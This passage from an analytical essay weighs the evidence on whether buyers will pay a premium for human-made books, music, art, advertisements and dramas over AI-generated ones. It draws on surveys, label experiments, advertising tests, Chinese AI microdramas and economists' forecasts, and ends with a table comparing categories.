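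Union agreements set minimum fees for many sessions, so when demand for drummers fell, they mostly got fewer bookings at much the same rate. Some adapted by programming drum machines, and bands kept hiring drummers for tours, where the audience could see them. Few listeners had ever known who was playing on a record, so they had little reason to pay more for a human drummer.

### When the audience can't see the maker

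Spectators at a concert or chess tournament can see the person they are paying to watch, but a text or sound file doesn't show who made it. In online chess, viewers may see a player's face while a hidden engine supplies the moves. Chess.com therefore uses monitoring software called Proctor in prize events for titled players, and it can compare a suspect's moves with an engine's choices. Juries for fiction prizes have a harder task, because no program can calculate the best next sentence and check how often a writer chose it.

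Handmade goods are closer to AI-era writing and music, since the buyer usually sees only the finished product and a label. The interviewer in handWERK points out that sellers sometimes label factory products "handmade". Schreier advises craftspeople to make better things and to show the whole process in pictures and video. Fuchs, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) found in *The value of making producers personal* that giving buyers personal information about a product's maker could significantly increase what they would pay. Novelists and singers can also tell buyers about themselves, but a convincing biography doesn't prove that its subject made the work.

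Some of the handmade premium may also depend on having a physical object. Kreuzbauer, King and Basu, in *The Mind in the Object*, argue that people value handmade objects and originals because they physically embody the maker's expression. This describes a painting or a pot, but not an ebook, which is a copy the author never touched. If they are right, the premium should help human painters more than human novelists, except those who sell manuscripts or signed copies.

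Price is one reason to be more optimistic about human-made books and songs than about handmade goods. Handmade mugs lost most of their market because they cost several times as much as factory-made ones, whereas streaming subscribers pay nothing extra to choose a human song. But human musicians still have much higher costs than someone generating songs by the thousand, so they need an audience large enough to cover them.

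## Which categories are likely to keep a human premium

Whether human writers, musicians and artists can find a large enough audience depends on why people care that a person made something. A fan who wants to see a particular singer will react differently to cheap AI songs than someone who objects to how AI companies got their training data. Researchers and critics have suggested that people value human work because it shows effort, gives them a bond with a person they know of, tells them about an experience someone lived through, or is scarce and confers status. Some people also object to AI on moral grounds.

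### Visible effort

People often judge quality partly by how much work something seems to have taken, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. The researcher Bowman told ECU, "Often I think art is beautiful because people make it," and pointed to the time and intention behind a work.

In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, about signs of effort in creative work, and 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made work. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the researchers specifically recruited people who regularly looked at digital creative work. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so a "yes" could mean a penny more or double the price, and nobody had to pay.

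The survey is weaker evidence about effort itself. When participants chose from seven signs of effort, process videos came first with 23.1%, followed by time spent (15.6%) and written explanations (15.0%). This ranking shows what people recognise as effort, which may differ from what makes them value a work. Sultana and colleagues describe the effect of these signs on perceived authenticity as statistically significant, but they calculated only averages and percentages. Participants also chose between human work with visible effort and AI work with no visible process, so those who chose the human work may have cared about the effort, the human or both.

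An experiment could separate the effects of the maker and the effort by varying them independently. If effort matters most, buyers should value an AI picture that took someone a week of prompting and revision above a sketch an artist finished in two minutes.

### A known person

Barmack points out that fans fall in love with artists as well as songs. The best evidence for this is that people pay far more to see a performer live than to hear the same songs at home, and that buyers can be willing to pay more for a product when they have personal information about its maker.

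Most label experiments don't test readers' attachment to a particular author. In the sixteen experiments on the AI disclosure penalty, readers usually knew almost nothing about the human author but still preferred work labelled as human, so some of the premium doesn't depend on knowing the author. A favourite author's name would probably increase the premium, but by an unknown amount.

In *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (The Irish Times, 2026), a columnist describes buying a chopping board from a local carpenter, who offered to fix any warping or re-sand it later. The columnist was therefore paying for a service as well as for a human maker. Novelists and musicians can rarely offer this kind of practical service, although some build a relationship with their audience through newsletters, signings and small concerts.

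### Testimony about a lived experience

A work can also matter because its maker witnessed the events it shows. Columbia Business School's *Why AI art leaves us unimpressed* describes experiments with artworks about hardship, such as scenes of natural disaster survivors. Viewers felt less empathy for the people shown when they believed AI had generated the artwork, and in some cases were less likely to donate money afterwards. One explanation is that an AI label makes viewers doubt that the people in the picture exist.

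This source should matter less for fiction, which doesn't claim that its events happened. Consistent with this, the AI penalty in the sixteen label experiments wasn't clearly larger for first-person stories than for third-person ones, though the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

Memoir depends on testimony much more. Some readers felt scammed by the award-winning memoir whose author says he wrote it with AI. But publishers have long sold ghostwritten celebrity memoirs, and many buyers know this and accept it because they want to read about the celebrity's life. A celebrity who replaced a ghostwriter with AI might lose few readers. Memoir could keep a human premium that benefits people with interesting lives but does little for professional writers.

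### Scarcity and status

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment, using real payments, on how much people would pay for an art print made by either a person or AI. When only one copy existed, people valued the human print much more than the AI print. When there were 500 copies, they valued the human print much less, while the value of the AI print did not change.

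So scarcity alone didn't raise the price. Imas thinks a human artist's print gives the buyer a connection with the artist, and that this connection is stronger when the print is the only one than when there are 500 copies. Or buyers may not believe an AI print can be scarce, since anyone could generate a similar one.

Either way, the result suggests a smaller human premium for works sold as copies. A novel or a recording exists in thousands of identical copies, so its premium should be closer to that of the 500 prints. The earlier auctions in which bidders were indifferent between human and AI work also used items that a machine could reproduce, but they were too small to rule out a modest premium.

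Some buyers may want human work because it is expensive and others know it is expensive. McGurk and Khachaturov distinguish a human premium from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price itself increases demand. They note that no one has systematically documented a Veblen effect for human-made work in markets full of AI. The experiments they cite support only the weaker claim that people will pay more for human work.

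### Moral objections

Some people avoid AI work because they think companies trained the models unfairly or because they want to protect artists' jobs. According to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, people find AI art less morally acceptable once they understand how companies make the systems that produce it.

Moral objections to AI art don't stop everyone from buying it. In early 2025, an auction of AI art at Christie's in New York raised more than $700,000 and beat its estimates, although more than 6,000 artists had protested. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) argues that presentation affects how valuable and ethical people think an artwork is, and that Christie's presented the AI works in a surprisingly traditional way. The protesters and the bidders were presumably different people, so the sale is weak evidence of how strongly most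 people object.

This part of the premium is also the easiest for AI companies to remove. If they paid artists for training data, some objectors would no longer have a reason to refuse AI work, though people who worry about jobs would still object. Players and voice actors complained about the text-to-speech in *ARC Raiders* even though it was licensed.

### Advertisements, where buyers want results

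Viewers don't pay for advertisements, and the brands that do mostly want sales. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026) describes a test in which the polling company and Syracuse University showed 20 advertisements to 3,000 American consumers. Ten were existing advertisements by professional teams for brands such as Cheerios, Fiat and Visa, and ten were AI versions.

Adam Peruta, a professor at Syracuse, had Google's Gemini work out a plausible brief for each human advertisement, including its audience, message and tone. Gemini then wrote a new concept and a list of shots, which OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 turned into an advertisement. The team didn't edit the videos, but regenerated some until a version seemed good enough.

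Most viewers of the AI advertisements did not recognise them as AI-made, though the two accounts of the test conflict on how many did. Ipsos reports that 25% of people who saw one were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives 13% and reports that the same share suspected the human advertisements of being AI-made.

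Human advertisements still got slightly higher ratings.

| Viewers who agreed that the advertisement was | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entertaining | 55% | 48% |
| Unique | 52% | 47% |
| Eye-catching | 56% | 52% |
| Imaginative | 49% | 46% |
| Something people will talk about | 40% | 37% |

Ipsos also used viewers' responses to calculate two indexes that predict an advertisement's effects. Human advertisements scored 14% higher than AI ones for short-term sales and 17% higher for the brand's long-term strength. Syracuse University reports that, on the short-term index, human advertisements averaged 11 points above the benchmark and AI ones averaged five points below it. Both indexes are predictions based on past campaigns, and nobody measured actual sales.

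The test also favoured the human side in some ways. Gemini wrote each brief from the human advertisement, so the human advertisement fitted the brief perfectly. All the human advertisements dated from before 2021, so some viewers may have remembered them, and the short-term index partly measures whether people remember an advertisement and its brand. With only ten pairs, one advertisement that scored 50 points above the others would raise its side's average by five points, and the human advertisement for the pet retailer Chewy was by far the most effective in the test.

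Ipsos also asked people to compare advertisements made with and without AI. About 46% said those made without AI were more emotionally engaging, and 18% chose those made with it. Since nobody had told the participants which advertisements AI had made, their answers mostly reflect their opinion of AI advertising in general.

Studies that counted clicks on real advertisements found AI ahead. In INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), an outdoor-activities company ran AI and human images on Instagram. People clicked on 0.98% of the AI advertisements they saw and 0.65% of those by a professional designer. The AI system had learned from field tests which images worked, so part of its lead probably came from testing. Eighteen months later, its images had a smaller lead over the company's current human-designed campaign, 3.38% to 3.24%.

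*AI in disguise*, by Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, analysed more than 16 billion views of display advertisements from over 7,000 advertisers. It found that advertisements with AI images did better than those without. According to the Technical University of Munich, the most successful were AI advertisements that people took for human work.

These results don't necessarily contradict the Ipsos test, because several of the 30-second videos had to tell a story, and a still image can earn a click without one. Ipsos found that AI did best with simple product messages, and the AI advertisement for Fiat, which called for humour and rebellion, was among the least moving. But the human and AI versions were both strong for Cheerios, whose brief was about keeping your heart healthy for the people who need you.

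Labels matter more than these differences in quality. In a study described by NYU Stern, fully AI-generated advertisements got up to 19% more clicks than human ones, but telling people about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. If both effects applied fully to one advertisement, the labelled AI version would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human one (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82). A brand would then prefer the AI version only if it didn't have to disclose the AI. In the Ipsos report, 79% of people wanted companies to disclose their use of AI.

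### AI microdramas in China

Microdramas are serials with very short episodes that people mostly watch on their phones. Storytelling was a weakness of the AI advertisements, but Chinese viewers now watch many AI-made dramas. Shangbao (2026), citing the analytics firm DataEye, reports that 38 of the 100 most popular *manju* (short videos based on online novels, comics or original scripts) had AI-generated actors in January 2026, up from 7 a year earlier. Those 38 had 2.55 billion views in total. The most popular title, about a mobile fortress in a frozen apocalypse, gained 230 million.

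Chart success and Ipsos's average rating measure different things. According to The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined*, companies were releasing more than 10,000 animated AI microdramas a month by the start of 2026, so a chart of 100 titles leaves out nearly all of them, including any terrible ones.

Lower costs help to explain the boom in AI dramas. The Ankler reports that AI can reduce the cost of a $100,000 live-action drama to $2,800, so a producer could make about 36 AI dramas for the price of one with actors. If a live-action drama had a 10% chance of becoming a hit and an AI drama had a 5% chance (invented figures), the chance of at least one hit among 36 independent AI dramas would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Producers may therefore switch to AI even if viewers prefer live action.

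Human performers have already lost work. In 2025, the film town of Hengdian was so crowded with crews that actors could hear the lines from neighbouring sets, according to Caixin Global's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). One actor, Cheng Qiao, earned 800 to 1,500 yuan a day there. The OECD's *AI-Generated Short Dramas Cause Addiction and Job Loss in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports compulsive viewing by older people and a 75% drop in live-action filming. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so the 75% figure is a rough guide at best.

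Microdrama actors were easy to replace partly because few viewers were attached to them. The boom in AI microdramas is therefore fairly good evidence that a large audience will accept AI actors in quick, plot-driven entertainment, but it is weak evidence about films that people choose because of a star. Even for microdramas, the viewing figures can't show how many people would have chosen human actors if they had compared two equally good versions.

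### The argument that spending will move towards human work

Some economists expect AI to increase demand for human work in parts of the economy. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that workers will move into what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer values. He compares this with how 40% of the American workforce moved from farms to factories and offices. When machines made food and manufactured goods cheaper, people had more money to spend on other things.

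He opens the MIT FutureTech version of his essay, *What will be scarce?* (2026), with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups and better seats, among other things, with keeping customers in its cafes. Since Starbucks changed several things at once, we can't tell from this example how much the baristas contributed.

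*What will remain for people to do?* makes a related argument about "preference limits", meaning tasks that people prefer a human to do even when a machine could do them more productively.

Dennis Zhang, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Rogelberg that people will adapt as consumers as well as workers, by paying more attention to the parts of a product that AI is less likely to have made. He studied smartphone apps and estimated that coding agents had increased launches by about 160% by April 2026, compared with two years earlier, but fewer apps reached ten reviews. Zhang said the results weren't causal, and that inexperienced developers may simply make worse apps. Newer apps may also have had less time to collect reviews.

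The economist Phil Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that even a mild preference for human work could keep much of the economy's income going to workers. The result depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. Suppose that each time the quantity of these goods doubles, the value of one more falls to 40% of what it was. If prices follow that value and nothing changes for human work, each doubling cuts spending on machine-made goods to 80% of its previous level (2 × 0.4). After ten doublings, that spending is 11% of its original level, and most spending goes to human work. But if the value of one more falls only to 60%, spending on machine-made goods rises by a fifth with each doubling and is about six times its original level after ten.

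Trammell expects something closer to the second outcome, because machines also produce new kinds of goods. He asked Patel to imagine a Mongolian economist centuries ago who predicted that people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and transport, and would spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and the share they spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell thinks either outcome is still possible, and Imas says that economists lack the demand data to tell which is more likely.

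Even if Imas is right, novelists and painters may not benefit much. He told Patel that performers are the wrong example, and suggested a doctor who leaves the paperwork to AI but still delivers the diagnosis and comforts the patient. The relational sector could grow a lot through medicine, teaching and hospitality while people spend no more on human-written books.

### Habituation, prices and hidden AI

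The AI penalty might fade as people get used to AI. CGTrader's chief executive told Rogelberg that 3D artists were apprehensive at first but have gradually adapted. Americans, however, are more worried about AI in daily life than they were in 2022. Familiarity would probably weaken a dislike of new technology, but not necessarily an attachment to a person. Chess fans have had two decades to get used to engines that play better than people, and they still prefer to watch humans.

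Even if people keep caring who made a work, price can still matter, especially for makers with small audiences. Suppose AI books sell for little more than the cost of distribution, a novelist needs £30,000 to spend a year writing a book, and each reader would pay £1 extra because a human wrote it. That premium brings in £100,000 if she has 100,000 readers, but only £1,000 if she has 1,000. Famous novelists could therefore live on a small premium, while new ones would need readers willing to pay a much larger one.

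The success of AI advertisements that look human suggests that sellers can also earn the human premium by hiding their use of AI. McGurk and Khachaturov report that in auctions by Graelin Mandel and Imas in 2026, even a little AI involvement made people value art much less, as though it had contaminated the work. Similarly, readers of prize-winning stories penalised AI-assisted writers about as much as AI alone. If this holds more widely, a musician who used AI for one drum track has nearly as much reason to hide it as someone who generated the whole song.

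McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely first on artists they know or can commission directly, and later on certificates and trusted brokers. That would help people who already have a reputation, at least until certificates become cheap and reliable enough for newcomers.

### How many people a premium could support

McGurk and Khachaturov warn that human work could sell for high prices but provide a living for few people. They expect much of the demand to come from rich buyers who want status. This seems plausible for paintings, but less so for paperbacks and streaming, where choosing human work costs the buyer little or nothing extra.

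A premium for human-written books could look large in total and still leave most writers needing another job. If ten million readers each paid an extra £10 a year for these books, and all of it went to writers, the total would be £100 million. Shared equally, that would pay 3,333 writers £30,000 each. But creative incomes are very unequal. If the top 1% of writers took 60% of the money, as the top acts did with concert revenue in 2017, the remaining £40 million could pay at most 1,333 others £30,000 each.

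People who lose creative work may find other jobs at lower pay. Imas told Patel that American telephone operators, whose work companies automated between about 1920 and 1940, mostly found other jobs but earned less. Overall employment could therefore stay high even if far fewer people made a living from illustration or session music.

### The categories compared

In the table, E marks a cell based mainly on evidence, and I marks an inference. A large premium means many buyers would pay substantially more for human work or refuse the AI version. A small premium matters mainly when works are similar in price and quality. The forecasts cover roughly the next ten years. High confidence means at least an 80% chance that the forecast is right, medium means 60% to 80%, and low means less than 60%.

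| Category | Blind quality | Label effect | Visibility of the maker | Behaviour in the market | Likely human premium and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live performance | Hard to test, because the audience sees the performer (I) | No direct test; probably large (I) | High (E) | Concertgoers paid about ten times the film price to see Taylor Swift; chess fans prefer human matches (E) | Large; high confidence (I) |
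| Memoir and literary fiction | Experts chose fine-tuned AI in 58% of short excerpts; whole books untested (E) | Story ratings about 3% to 6% lower; memoir untested (E) | Medium: readers may know the author but don't see the writing (I) | No good comparison of sales (I) | Large for memoirs and famous novelists, small for unknown ones; medium confidence (I) |
| Genre fiction | Lay readers chose prompted AI in 57% of short excerpts; whole books untested (E) | Probably similar to other stories (I) | Low to medium, higher for authors of popular series (I) | Self-published titles with signs of AI sold less, perhaps for other reasons (E) | Small; low confidence (I) |
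| Songs by known artists | German listeners slightly preferred unlabelled AI songs, but not to songs by their favourite artists (E) | Less willingness to replay or pay (E) | High, through concerts and video (I) | Spotify says verified people are over 99% of the artists its users search for (E) | Large; medium confidence (I) |
| Background music | Probably at least equal for many uses (I) | No measurable drop in ratings for electronic dance music (E) | Low (I) | Many playlists contain AI tracks, often without their owners knowing (E) | Near zero; medium confidence (I) |
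| Original art | AI pictures were among readers' favourites on a screen; physical paintings untested (E) | Lower estimates of price (E) | High when the buyer knows the artist (I) | Buyers valued a single human print well above an AI one; Christie's AI sale beat its estimates (E) | Large for unique objects; medium confidence (I) |
| Stock images | AI images probably meet most customers' needs (I) | Small at most, since labelled AI images sold about as often as new human ones (E) | Low (I) | Sales of human images fell by about 30% (E) | Near zero; high confidence (I) |
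| Games | Players enjoyed human and AI levels about equally; whole games untested (E) | No good randomised test; probably negative for art and voices (I) | Low for code, higher for art and voices (I) | Games that declare AI get fewer reviews, but some are hits (E) | Small for art and voices, near zero for code; low confidence (I) |
| Advertising | Human videos led in the Ipsos test; AI images led in click studies (E) | 31.5% fewer clicks (E) | Low (I) | AI images did better across 16 billion views (E) | Near zero without disclosure, small with it; medium confidence (I) |

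The row for known artists doesn't apply well to a musician with no following, because listeners have no bond with her yet. Her songs are often heard in playlists, where they compete with background music. Playing live would help her more than labelling her recordings as human-made, because people who have seen her perform have a reason to look for her songs later.

Original art also divides into physical and digital work. A painter sells scarce canvases that she has touched herself, while a digital illustrator sells files that anyone can copy. The illustrator is therefore closer to a stock-image seller, unless clients want her in particular. Samuel Goldberg, who studied the stock-image site, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that AI squeezing people out of such markets altogether was "a real policy concern".

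Genre fiction is among the hardest categories to forecast. The success of AI microdramas suggests that many people will accept AI in fast, plot-driven stories, and romance and crime readers may read several books a month, so price matters to them. But these readers also follow authors through long series, and a novel takes hours of attention, while a microdrama episode takes a minute or two. If AI can write good full-length novels, established authors' series will probably keep their readers longer than stand-alone books by unknown authors.
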